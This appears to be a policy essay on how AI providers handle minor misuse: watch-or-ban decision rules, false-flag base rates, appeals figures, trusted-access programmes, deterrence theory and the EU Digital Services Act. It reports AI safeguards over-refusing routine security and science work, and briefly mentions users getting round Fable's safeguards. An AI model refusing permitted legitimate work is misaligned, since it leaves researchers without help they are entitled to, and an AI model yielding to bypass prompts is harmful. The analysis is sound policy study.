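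Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April, and survivors later filed 30 more, according to a news report republished by the law firm Edelson. They argue that OpenAI should have notified the police when it closed the account. British Columbia filed its own suit in California in September. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports a complaint by the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, that the company would not hand over the conversations. OpenAI has since lost a bid to keep them secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*).

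Sharma also wants the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies are clearly accountable. The justice minister's office replied that the criminal law already applies to them as it does to other companies. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted by The Canadian Press (2026), thinks existing offences and the pending Bill C-34 will be enough.

That bill, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), would not make chatbot companies report threats to the police, at least as the government introduced it in June. It would require a chatbot to end a conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. This might suit a distressed teenager better than a ban, silent watching or a call to the police. However, the requirement depends on the user expressing an intention,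 and someone who presents a plan as fiction may never do so.

Companies would also have to tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any", they use for notifying the police and how many notifications they made, which would provide the missing referral figures. The government could add further duties by regulation, perhaps including a duty to report. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

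### A rule for watching or banning

Whether to watch for another week depends on what the provider could still learn and on what the user could do in the meantime. Let *q* be the chance that another week reveals something useful that the logs don't already show, and *B* the harm that someone could prevent by acting on it. Let *h* be the harm the provider expects the user to do with the model's help during that week, *d* the share of it that a ban would really prevent, and *c* the cost of watching. Waiting makes sense if

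q × B > d × h + c

Displacement affects *d*. If a banned user can carry on just as well with another model, a ban prevents little harm and the provider loses little by waiting. This strengthens the case for watching and weakens the case for acting quickly on phishing templates.

The minor case is a single template from an account with a clean history. Suppose that one such user in 1,000 is an adversary who would do $5,000 of harm in a week, so that *h* is $5 on average, and that a ban would prevent 30 percent of it, or $1.50. If the user is an adversary, an investigator has a 10 percent chance of learning something that would prevent $50,000 of harm, which is worth $5 per user on average. An hour of the investigator's time costs perhaps $100, so manual monitoring isn't worthwhile. But automated monitoring that costs 10 cents and provides half the benefit would be worth $2.50, which is more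 than the $1.60 total of the monitoring cost and the harm a ban would have prevented. The provider should leave the account open and monitor it automatically, even before counting the harm a ban would do to the other 999 users.

The earlier account with forty templates aimed at one hospital's staff is the serious case. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each week of an attack that does $5 million of damage. Then *h* is $1 million, and a ban that prevents 30 percent of it saves $300,000. If another week of watching has a 25 percent chance of identifying the people behind the account, and identifying them would prevent $800,000 of harm to *other* targets, the information is worth $200,000. That is less than the ban saves, so the provider should close the account now.

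The provider could also warn the hospital. If the warning cuts the chance of a successful attack to 5 percent, the harm a ban would prevent falls to $75,000. Even with $5,000 for an investigator, watching for a week now costs $80,000 and yields information worth $200,000. Under the rule, the provider should wait, as long as it can bring in the police or someone else able to act on what it finds.

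Watching becomes less worthwhile as the investigators run out of things to learn. If the chance of a useful discovery falls to 12 percent in the second week and 6 percent in the third, the expected value of the information falls to $96,000 and then $48,000, while watching still costs $80,000 a week. The provider should then close the account after two weeks, even if it hasn't found out who is behind it.

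## The cost to legitimate users

The rule for deciding whether to watch or ban a user did not account for the 999 people in 1,000 who ask for the same phishing template and plan nothing worse. The last premise of the argument for early enforcement is that the benefit of acting on minor misuse outweighs the harm to those people. Because adversaries are rare, even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag people who are not adversaries.

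### Counting the wrong flags

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts and 1 in 10,000 belongs to an adversary. It runs a detector for minor signals, such as requests for phishing templates, which catches 80 percent of the adversaries and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else. The numbers are invented, but they give a sense of the problem:

adversaries flagged = 10,000 × 0.8 = 8,000

others flagged = 99,990,000 × 0.005 ≈ 500,000

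The detector flags about 62 ordinary users for each adversary, so a flagged account has only a 1.6 percent chance of belonging to an adversary. A more sensitive detector would barely help, since catching every adversary would still leave 50 wrong flags for each correct one. The provider would have to cut the error rate among ordinary users from 0.5 percent to 0.008 percent to flag equal numbers of ordinary users and adversaries.

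Some of the 500,000 will have broken a rule, like a student who was curious about what the model would write. They still count as errors here because the sanction is meant to deter adversaries, and these users are not adversaries.

The harm from wrongly flagging users depends on what the provider does after a flag. If it bans every flagged user, and each wrongly banned user loses an account worth $50 to them, the bans cost legitimate users about $3,100 for each adversary caught. That could be worthwhile. If an adversary does $5,000 of harm a week and a ban prevents 30 percent of it, the prevented harm would exceed the cost in just over two weeks.

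But some people lose far more than $50. If one in 100 wrongly banned users runs a business that loses $20,000 before it recovers, the cost rises to about $15,600 per adversary, and the bans take more than ten weeks to pay off. Many malicious users also never manage to do $5,000 of harm.

### Why flags repeat

A provider could require more evidence before banning anyone, for example by checking every account in three separate months and banning only those that the detector flags each time. If the errors were independent, an ordinary user would have a 0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005 chance of three flags, or 1 in 8 million. About a dozen ordinary users would lose their accounts, along with 10,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 5,120 adversaries.

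False flags tend to fall on the same people repeatedly, because the detector reacts to what people do, and most people do much the same thing from month to month. A security researcher who analyzes malware will keep sending requests that look like an attacker's. If all the false flags fell on one account in 100, and each of those accounts had a 50 percent chance of being flagged in any month, the average error rate would be 0.5 percent a month, but about 1,250 of every million users would be wrongly flagged three months in a row.

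| Rule for a ban | Adversaries banned | Others banned | Others per adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 8,000 | 500,000 | 62 |
| Three flags, independent errors | 5,120 | 12 | under 0.01 |
| Three flags, errors concentrated on 1% of accounts | 5,120 | 125,000 | 24 |

Counting flags before acting protects a novelist who is flagged once for writing a convincing villain. It does much less for people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, and they bear nearly all of the remaining burden.

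Complaints from these people suggest that the concentrated version is closer to the truth. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that once Claude's safeguards had flagged something in a conversation, they could reject even a simple follow-up message, and researchers had to restart the session. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can restrict an entire account in a similar way. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a suspicious request went to an older model with weaker hacking skills, and that repeated flags could send all of a user's requests there until the user joined a verification programme or waited out the restriction. Users had reported dozens of false positives by then.

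Anthropic's Fable 5 drew the loudest complaints when it came out in June 2026. PoweredByAI's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes IBM researcher Valentina Palmiotti, who found that the model refused even to read a blog post if it touched on security. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes the law firm's tests, in which security professionals set off the safeguards with routine work that would not have helped an attacker.

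Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello'* that Anthropic had warned the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and had said they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. With that average, they could still trigger several times a day for a malware analyst and almost never for an accountant.

The effect on scientific questions can be large too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testers counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93 to 56 percent, and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

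Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of harmless requests that are close to harmful ones, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It can also narrow the margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes in August that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. If Anthropic's judgement in August was sound, most of the earlier diversions did not protect anyone.

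Most of these complaints concern blocked requests, and a block harms a user much less than a ban does. But under early enforcement the same flags would count against the account, and the users with the most flags would include many who find and fix security flaws.

### What the text of a request can't show

Better classifiers would prevent some of these errors, but they cannot prevent those that arise when a legitimate user and an adversary send the same request. Three biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are examples.

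One grant application that reached Claude through a reseller concerned the orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. These viruses have about 200 genes, many of which disable the immune system of the animal they infect. The applicant proposed to find the genes that shut down a particular antiviral defence, and to confirm that a virus lacking one of them makes mice less ill. A vaccine developer could use the results to weaken a virus, but someone building a weapon could use them to preserve or strengthen the same genes.

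Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the experimental design, the dosing and the statistics. Anthropic's classifiers did not block it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

In another case, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of toxins from several groups of venomous animals, and then software that generated improved versions of them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also covered toxins that cause paralysis, some of them related to substances under export control. Overlap between medical and weapons research is common in this field. Several countries tried to make a weapon out of botulinum toxin, which doctors now inject in tiny doses to treat migraines and muscle spasms.

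The third researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme, again mostly with medical aims. The work also covered a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus on the World Health Organization's list of the greatest epidemic threats. When Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, the researcher told it to keep the descriptions of the bacterial toxin and the viral proteins vague. That is the most suspicious detail in the three cases, though scientists also sometimes hide unpublished work from competitors.

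Asking the researchers what they intended might not have settled the matter, since they may not have known what their work was for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic points out that users who openly state a malicious aim are often not very sophisticated, so a provider that relies on stated intent will tend to miss the most capable malicious users.

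Anthropic's classifier allowed the venom and toxin work by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from information about known weapons. The company does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It concluded that a classifier alone cannot permit the good uses of such research while preventing the bad ones. It closed the accounts in the venom and toxin cases because the users were in places where it doesn't offer Claude. That rule is much easier to apply than a judgement about intent, but it applies equally to harmless scientists in those places.

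A search limited to suspicious institutions still catches legitimate users. Most of the roughly 35 research efforts in Anthropic's 30-day search were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable potential for harm. Banning everyone in that group would mostly have banned scientists doing ordinary work, even though the search had already excluded nearly all of the provider's users.

Cybersecurity has the same difficulty. In June 2026, Amazon found a way to make Fable write proofs of concept, small programs that show a security flaw is real. Defenders use them to understand and fix flaws, and attackers can turn them into weapons. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's findings and thought the prompts were designed to support defensive work. According to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding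 the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, the US government put export controls on Fable that month partly because of a report that people could bypass its safeguards. If experts who have read the same prompts disagree about whether they are dangerous, a classifier is unlikely to settle the question.

### Bans and appeals

The best public evidence on wrongful bans comes from appeals. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Its figures for late 2024, early 2025 and late 2025 allow a comparison.

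| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The 42,000 successful appeals in 2026 amount to about 1 in 270 bans. If the users who did not appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans. That is probably much too high, because a reseller who registers accounts in bulk has little reason to appeal each ban. But some innocent people will not bother to appeal over a free account, and reviewers will wrongly reject some who do. The real number must be above 42,000, but the published figures don't allow a much more precise estimate.

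It is also unclear why appeals began to succeed three times as often. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned far more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The totals also mix misuse with other kinds of breach.

These figures, including Anthropic's low rate of confirmed mistakes, are a poor guide to early enforcement, which would act on weaker evidence. A provider that banned people after one weak flag, like those from the detector in the example, would be wrong about 98 times in 100, and presumably a much larger share of banned users would appeal than the 3.5 percent who did so at Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic therefore evidently requires stronger evidence than one such flag.

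Anthropic lets people who lose an individual account for breaking its usage rules log in to appeal, export their data or delete the account. This makes a wrongful ban less damaging for a student with two years of coursework in the account, but it doesn't help a business whose product has stopped working. No AI Lockout, a campaign against account closures, complains that ordinary users get only a form and no reply, while someone with a large public following can sometimes embarrass a company into reviewing the ban.

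OpenAI's temporary restrictions do less damage when applied by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges in *Cybersecurity checks* that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research, but a wrongly restricted customer can ask support to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

### When restrictions are worth their cost

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anderljung and Hazell call the general problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They divide misuse into three stages: a malicious person gains access to a capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces the consequences. Measures at the first stage tend to hinder legitimate users most because they restrict the capability itself. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer to act later where possible, for example by removing harmful images from social media or prosecuting the people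 who made them.

They think restricting a capability makes most sense when some or all of three conditions hold: the potential harm is especially large, later-stage measures do not work well alone, and the provider can target the restriction precisely.

A phishing template does badly on the first condition and little better on the second, since email filters and banks' fraud checks already stop many of the attacks it would be used in. Research on dangerous viruses easily meets the first condition and probably meets the second, because nobody can recall a virus after its release. But the biology cases suggest that this research fails the third.

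Anderljung and Hazell's example of a well-targeted measure is adjusting the access of users who *consistently* produce inappropriate content. They add that this works only if the classifier is reliable enough. Their example supports sanctions for a pattern of violations, but not acting on a single mild one.

Detecting minor misuse also reduces users' privacy, even when every enforcement decision is correct. A detector has to scan the conversations of all 100 million users, although it flags only half a million of them. This scanning is harder to justify when the breaches are more trivial. Mishcon de Reya suggests that Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its most capable models may put off privacy-conscious customers who have done nothing to get flagged.

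The law focuses more on monitoring that governments require than on monitoring that companies choose to do. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) examines American law for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. Under older Supreme Court rulings, people have little claim to privacy in information they hand to a company, such as bank records. In 2018 the Court made an exception for records of where a phone has been, partly because they reveal so much about a person. Chatbot conversations can reveal intimate thoughts directly, so de Mello Barreto expects that courts may protect them more strongly than bank records and may be suspicious of any law that requires blanket monitoring.

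De Mello Barreto would limit required monitoring to catastrophic threats, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Automated systems would scan only for predefined signs of these threats, and the police could not use the findings for any other purpose. Companies would delete the records after a set period, independent boards would check that the monitoring did not expand, and users could sue if someone misused their data.

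This argument counts against a law that would make every provider flag phishing templates, but not against OpenAI flagging them under its own terms. De Mello Barreto also warns that even a duty to report misuse could backfire, because a company that must report whatever it finds may decide to look less.

### Losing customers to laxer providers

Legitimate customers can switch providers as easily as adversaries can, so a strict provider may also lose them and their fees to a less strict rival. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, the reply to an angry user said that the model's stricter filters were wrongly blocking a lot of legitimate code. It suggested switching to OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.6.

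If enough customers leave, every provider has a reason to tolerate slightly more misuse than it would like. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research arm, describes a "safety penalty" for defenders when safeguards block their work. It advises organisations to track how often models refuse and to use the results to plan for independence from those models.

The commercial penalty does not look enormous so far. On Agents' Last Exam, another test described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6 percent of those its safeguards diverted to an older model. Its combined score was 22.0 percent, compared with 24.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A customer who switched to OpenAI over a difference that small would also meet safeguards there, because OpenAI diverted suspicious requests in Codex in much the same way.

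The objection is stronger when the alternative is an open-weight model, because security teams already know how to run their own software and are among the customers best able to switch.

### Trusted access

Trusted access programmes are meant to reduce the trade-off by giving vetted users capabilities that a provider withholds from others. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers for security work, which the company introduced in October 2026.

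| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

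Individual applicants need a paid plan and must pass Anthropic's identity check. Organisations must supply registration details and attest to security measures such as replacing API keys frequently. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must also provide evidence of its work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. It normally stores members' data to check for misuse. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent.

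OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and its approved members get fewer refusals from some of OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red adds models specialised in hacking and is open only to organisations. Individuals who want Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. The key helps protect verified accounts, which are worth more to thieves than ordinary ones. Members may not resell access or build it into products for customers.

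In the earlier example, such a programme would help the people whom requiring three flags failed to protect, those whose work attracts flags. If 90 percent of these million people became verified, and the provider stopped counting flags from their approved work, the three-flag rule would ban about 12,500 innocent users instead of 125,000, or 2.4 for each adversary instead of 24.

The programmes are probably still far too small to greatly reduce the number of innocent users banned. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* described an expansion in April 2026 to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. If 10,000 of the million joined, that number would fall by only about 1 percent.

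Some legitimate users will not know that they need to join a verification program. The technology writer Mike Loukides had used Claude every day for a couple of months to summarise about a dozen news sites. One day Claude stopped producing the summaries. The error message said that the model's "intentionally broad safeguards" had flagged the request, and it invited him to apply for the Cyber Verification Program. It seems unreasonable to make someone prove that they are a security professional to get a news digest.

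A trainer who sends mock phishing emails might struggle to find the right tier. Anthropic puts imitating an adversary under Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. If the trainer works for outside clients, the company also requires a separate approval. Free users cannot join, and approved members may still run into blocks.

Eligibility also depends on things an honest applicant cannot change. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its rules. The addendum OpenAI attaches to its contracts with participating organisations removes the usual caps on the customer's liability, which a small firm may find harder to accept than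 a large one.

Verification proves who someone is, but it is much weaker evidence of what they will do. One of the undergraduates in GTG-10007 had interned at a security company, and a similar person in a supported country could probably pass as a defender. A dishonest verified user would get more help from the model than an ordinary user, so the provider has to watch verified accounts too. But the provider would know the person's name, and that person could not replace the account for $5.

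## Choosing a response to a minor violation

Most of the harm to legitimate users comes from bans, but a provider can act on a phishing template without banning anyone. It then has to decide how severe the first sanction should be and how quickly to escalate later ones. Economists and scholars of regulation studied this problem long before AI models existed.

### Leaving users a reason to stop

Heavier punishments deter more and often cost no more to impose, but punishing every offence equally heavily removes the incentive to choose a lesser offence over a greater one. This incentive is called marginal deterrence. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars and so "had just as well take $5,000".

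Banning accounts for minor violations can also push users toward more serious ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fraudster can ask a model for a phishing template worth $12 to them or a complete fake banking site worth $20. The provider catches either request 20 percent of the time, and the account is worth $50 to the fraudster, so the risk of a ban costs them $10 on average. If the provider bans people for both, the template is worth a net $2 and the site $10, so the fraudster asks for the site. If it only warns people about templates, the template is worth the full $12 and the site still $10, so the fraudster asks for the template.

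A warning also has a drawback, because someone who values the template at $8 would not risk a ban for it but might risk a warning.

Capability-building adversaries pose a bigger problem. Stigler's thief chooses between a small crime and a large one, but an intruder may commit small breaches to become able to commit a large one. In the earlier example, 40 practice requests, each with a 5 percent chance of a ban, cost the intruder $40. If the provider only warns people about such requests, practice costs nothing. So marginal deterrence supports leniency towards someone who might stop at the template, but not towards someone who is using templates as a step to a larger breach.

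A provider can serve both purposes by increasing the penalty with each breach. It can also pursue serious misuse harder, which could mean closing linked accounts or calling the police. Stigler expected the state to pursue larger crimes more tenaciously, which raises the chance of punishment as well as its size. These measures do little to deter a fraudster with a $5 throwaway account.

Stigler also pointed out that punishing innocent people encourages crime, because it reduces how much a person's risk of punishment rises when they offend. The detector in the previous section flagged 80 percent of adversaries each month, but also half of the people whose ordinary work resembles an attack. If every flag led to a ban, a malware analyst who turned to crime would raise their monthly risk of a ban only from 50 to 80 percent.

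### Starting with persuasion

Stigler thought heavy penalties were unnecessary for first-time offenders, since many had offended almost by accident and would not do it again. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) developed a similar idea into a theory of how governments should regulate businesses. The theory draws on Braithwaite's fieldwork with companies such as nursing homes and coal mines, where managers cared about money but often also about obeying the law and looking after people.

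A regulator that relies only on persuasion lets greedy companies take advantage of it. One that relies mostly on punishment insults well-meaning companies, which then stop cooperating, and spends time in court that it could have spent on inspections. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates until a company cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies again.

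*Responsive Regulation*, by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, arranges a regulator's sanctions in a pyramid. Most cases end at the bottom, with persuasion. A company that doesn't respond gets a warning letter, then a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of its licence and finally loss of the licence. The steps in between matter because a regulator that can only close a business will rarely dare to do it, and companies know this. An AI provider that can only refuse requests or ban users has the same problem when someone asks for a phishing template, since a ban seems excessive and a refusal too mild.

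The threat at the top also reassures people who are willing to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War and concluded that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. He thought the remaining 75 percent would probably comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. That was one official's impression, and nobody knows the corresponding percentages for users of AI models.

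Persuasion depends on a continuing relationship. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that it will fail with a profit-seeker whom the regulator meets only once, as in many kinds of fraud. Tit-for-tat gives a persistent cheat only one free chance, but someone with 3,000 accounts gets one on each account. The malware developer who used each ChatGPT account for a single conversation would never have moved up from the bottom of the pyramid.

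Fines and warnings also do little to deter people who don't respond to incentives. For them, Ayres and Braithwaite recommend sanctions that incapacitate, such as taking away a licence.

### Concentrating on a few

Escalation requires staff to confirm breaches, and a provider has limited staff. Mark Kleiman, who helped evaluate Hawaii's HOPE programme, studied this constraint with Beau Kilmer in a 2009 paper. The abstract, in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), starts from the premise that punishment is scarce, costly and painful, so the best strategy deters people with as little of it as possible.

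Suppose that 100 users each send one violating request a week, worth $10 to them. The provider's staff can confirm and punish ten violations a week, each with a suspension that costs the user $40. Users stop if the chance of a suspension is above 25 percent, because the expected cost is then more than $10.

If the provider spreads its effort evenly, each user has a 10 percent chance of a suspension and an expected cost of $4. This deters nobody, so the provider suspends 520 accounts a year without reducing the number of violations.

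Suppose instead that the provider picks 20 users and tells them that it will check their requests before anyone else's. Even if all 20 carry on, ten will be suspended, so each faces a 50 percent chance of suspension and an expected cost of $20. They test the threat for a week and then stop. The staff can then make the same threat to another 20 users, while keeping the original 20 at the front of the queue. After five weeks and 50 suspensions, all 100 users have stopped, without the provider hiring anyone.

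Kleiman calls this "dynamic concentration" in a 2009 Volokh Conspiracy blog post, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*. A temporary increase in enforcement capacity can have the same lasting effect. If the provider could punish 30 violations a week, the chance of suspension would be 30 percent and everyone would stop. It could then go back to punishing ten a week, because a single user who started again would almost certainly be suspended. But if more than 40 users started again at once, the chance would fall below 25 percent and violating would be worthwhile again. Keeping a fixed queue guards against this, since the 20 users at the front face at least a 50 percent chance whatever the others do.

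Tougher enforcement can lead to less punishment. *When Brute Force Fails*, Kleiman's report to the US Department of Justice, describes total punishment as an inverted U, low when penalties are very lenient or very severe and highest when they are moderate.

The argument works only if users know about the threat and mind the penalty. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review of policing programmes that use this approach, stresses that the police have to advertise the threat and deliver it directly to the people concerned. In the example, someone who can replace a suspended account for $5 would carry on even if suspension were certain. The provider would have to threaten the loss of something harder to replace, such as a reseller's business or a verified identity.

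Staff numbers may also limit a provider less than a police force, because software can warn or suspend millions of people. But it is still hard to be confident that a flag is right. If staff have to confirm each breach before a serious sanction, acting on every phishing template would spread them very thinly, as in the version of the example where nobody stops.

### Article 23 of the Digital Services Act

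Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires online platforms to suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content". The platform must warn the user first, and the suspension must last for a reasonable period.

Before suspending anyone, the platform has to consider at least how many illegal items the user provided in a given period, what share of the user's total they made up, how serious they were, and, if the platform can tell, what the user intended. If the platform looked only at the share, an adversary could hide illegal items among ordinary requests. Forty phishing templates are 80 percent of 50 requests but only 1 percent of 4,000. The platform must also explain its policy in its terms and give examples of what it takes into account.

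Article 23 of the Digital Services Act doesn't seem to cover most conversations with an AI model, because it applies only to online platforms. The Act defines these as services that store information for users and make it public at their request. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's designation requires its provider to assess and reduce wider risks, such as harm to minors, by January 2027, but doesn't bring it under Article 23.

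Parts of ChatGPT may still qualify as online platforms. Lorente and Gardhouse argue in *Between search and platform* (2026) that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build and can publish for others, usually meet the definition. Private prompts don't, because ChatGPT does not make them available to the public. Conversations that users share through a link don't either, at least while there is no public directory of them. Article 23 therefore probably doesn't cover a scammer who privately asks for a phishing template, but it might cover one who publishes a custom GPT that writes them.

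OpenAI seems to accept that Article 23 has some relevance to its services. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists suspensions under that article among the reported items, and covers ChatGPT, the catalogue of GPTs and a developer forum.

Article 23 could also cover other chatbots if they publish what users write. Lorente and Gardhouse think it may already cover Meta's assistant, because people's conversations with it can appear publicly. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, is already under investigation under the Act. That investigation doesn't bring private conversations with Grok under Article 23.

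*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the Commission has not settled whether it will ever designate the chat function separately. Even if it did, Article 23 would be hard to apply to a phishing template, because the model writes the text and the user only asks for it. Asking for a mild template also often breaks a company's rules without being manifestly illegal.

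### Five policies and four users

Since the law leaves most of the choice to the provider, it helps to compare five policies for a minor breach:

- **Ignore.** The provider answers the request and keeps no record.
- **Block only.** It refuses the request and does nothing else.
- **Warn and count strikes.** It refuses, warns the user after each of the first two breaches it detects, and closes the account after the third.
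- **Record silently.** It refuses without a warning, keeps a record and compares accounts. Once the pattern is clear, it closes every account it can link and calls the police if someone is in danger.
- **Ban at first breach.** It refuses and closes the account immediately.

The table gives the main effect of each policy on four kinds of user. These are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, since nobody has tested the policies against each other.

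| Policy | Curious student | Small-time scammer | Lone person patiently seeking a weapon | State group with thousands of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Block only | Denies | Denies some requests | Denies some requests | Denies some requests |
| Warn and count strikes | Deters | Deters if the account matters to them, otherwise incapacitates briefly | Incapacitates briefly, if strikes don't expire | Denies some requests |
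| Record silently | Denies | Incapacitates briefly | Incapacitates if the police act in time | Incapacitates for a while |
| Ban at first breach | Deters, and incapacitates needlessly | Deters if the account matters to them, otherwise incapacitates briefly | Incapacitates briefly | Denies some requests |

The student's case is the easiest. On Facebook, deleting a comment and warning its author roughly halved further rule-breaking, and a student who hadn't known the rule has even more reason to change. A refusal alone might be enough. Silently recording the violation adds nothing to the refusal, because no pattern of violations follows. A ban would deter other students who heard about it, but it would punish someone who would probably have stopped after a warning.

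The effect on the scammer depends on what the account is worth to them. Suppose it is a $5 throwaway and the provider catches half of all requests for templates. The scammer gets an average of three templates before the third strike, but only one before a first-breach ban. Each template costs about $1.67 under the strike policy and $5 under the ban, and both are cheap for somebody who hopes to make $1,000.

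A policy that allows several strikes and soon erases them works poorly against the person seeking a weapon, whom a provider should worry about most. Suppose this person needs 100 requests and the provider has a 5 percent chance of detecting each one, as in the calculation based on Redwood Research's plan. A first-breach ban would close the account before they finish in 99.4 percent of cases, and a three-strike rule would do so in about 88 percent. But if the provider erases strikes every three months and the person sends only ten requests in each period, the chance that they ever get three strikes in one period is about 11 percent.

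Banning someone at the first violation works better in theory, unless they open another account. Silently recording their activity gives them less information about how close they are to a sanction, and lets the provider see that 20 harmless-looking questions belong to one project. But the provider has to recognise the pattern before the person has learned enough, and closing the account matters less than whether the police can step in. Blocking dangerous answers remains essential throughout, because even one can't be taken back.

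Under the three-strike rule, a state group with 3,000 accounts could commit 6,000 detected breaches without losing any accounts. Under a first-breach ban, each detected breach would cost the group $5, and replacing every account would cost $15,000, which is trivial for a government. Only silent recording lets the provider treat the 3,000 accounts as one offender. Even then, the group may have more accounts in reserve, as the Alibaba operators did when Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 of theirs.

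These comparisons assume that the provider knows who it is dealing with, but all four users may send the same first message, and most people who send it will resemble the student. A provider can partly combine the policies by warning the user about the request without revealing which accounts it has linked or what it has inferred from them. The student needs only the warning, and the state group learns little from a vague one.

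Stigler's view of punishment as statistical inference supports this combination. He compared choosing a penalty to estimating a person's lasting tendency to offend from a sample of their behaviour. The estimate becomes more accurate the longer the authorities observe the person, and a single template is only one observation. A longer record helps much less with people such as malware analysts, who still need trusted access.

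### What providers say they do

No major provider says it ignores minor violations or bans people for any first violation. OpenAI comes closest to a system of warnings and strikes. Its *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024, describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and warns users that OpenAI may close their accounts. If the misuse continues, OpenAI may disable the service concerned or close the whole account. Staff typically review the individual violations that can lead to a closure, and users can generally appeal to a person.

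According to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, users can receive a warning because of the model's output as well as their own prompts, so a student might receive one for something the model wrote unexpectedly. For egregious violations, such as uploading images of child sexual abuse, OpenAI closes the account without taking the earlier steps.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) warns that people who break the rules may lose access "or experience other penalties". The company's threat investigations, which look for patterns across accounts, are closer to silent recording.

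Anthropic also combines the two approaches. It warns ordinary users. For malicious actors, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators detect concerning activity, study the methods, work out who is responsible where the evidence allows, and then ban the accounts involved. The company then uses the findings to improve its classifiers. Investigating before banning fits the case for watching first.

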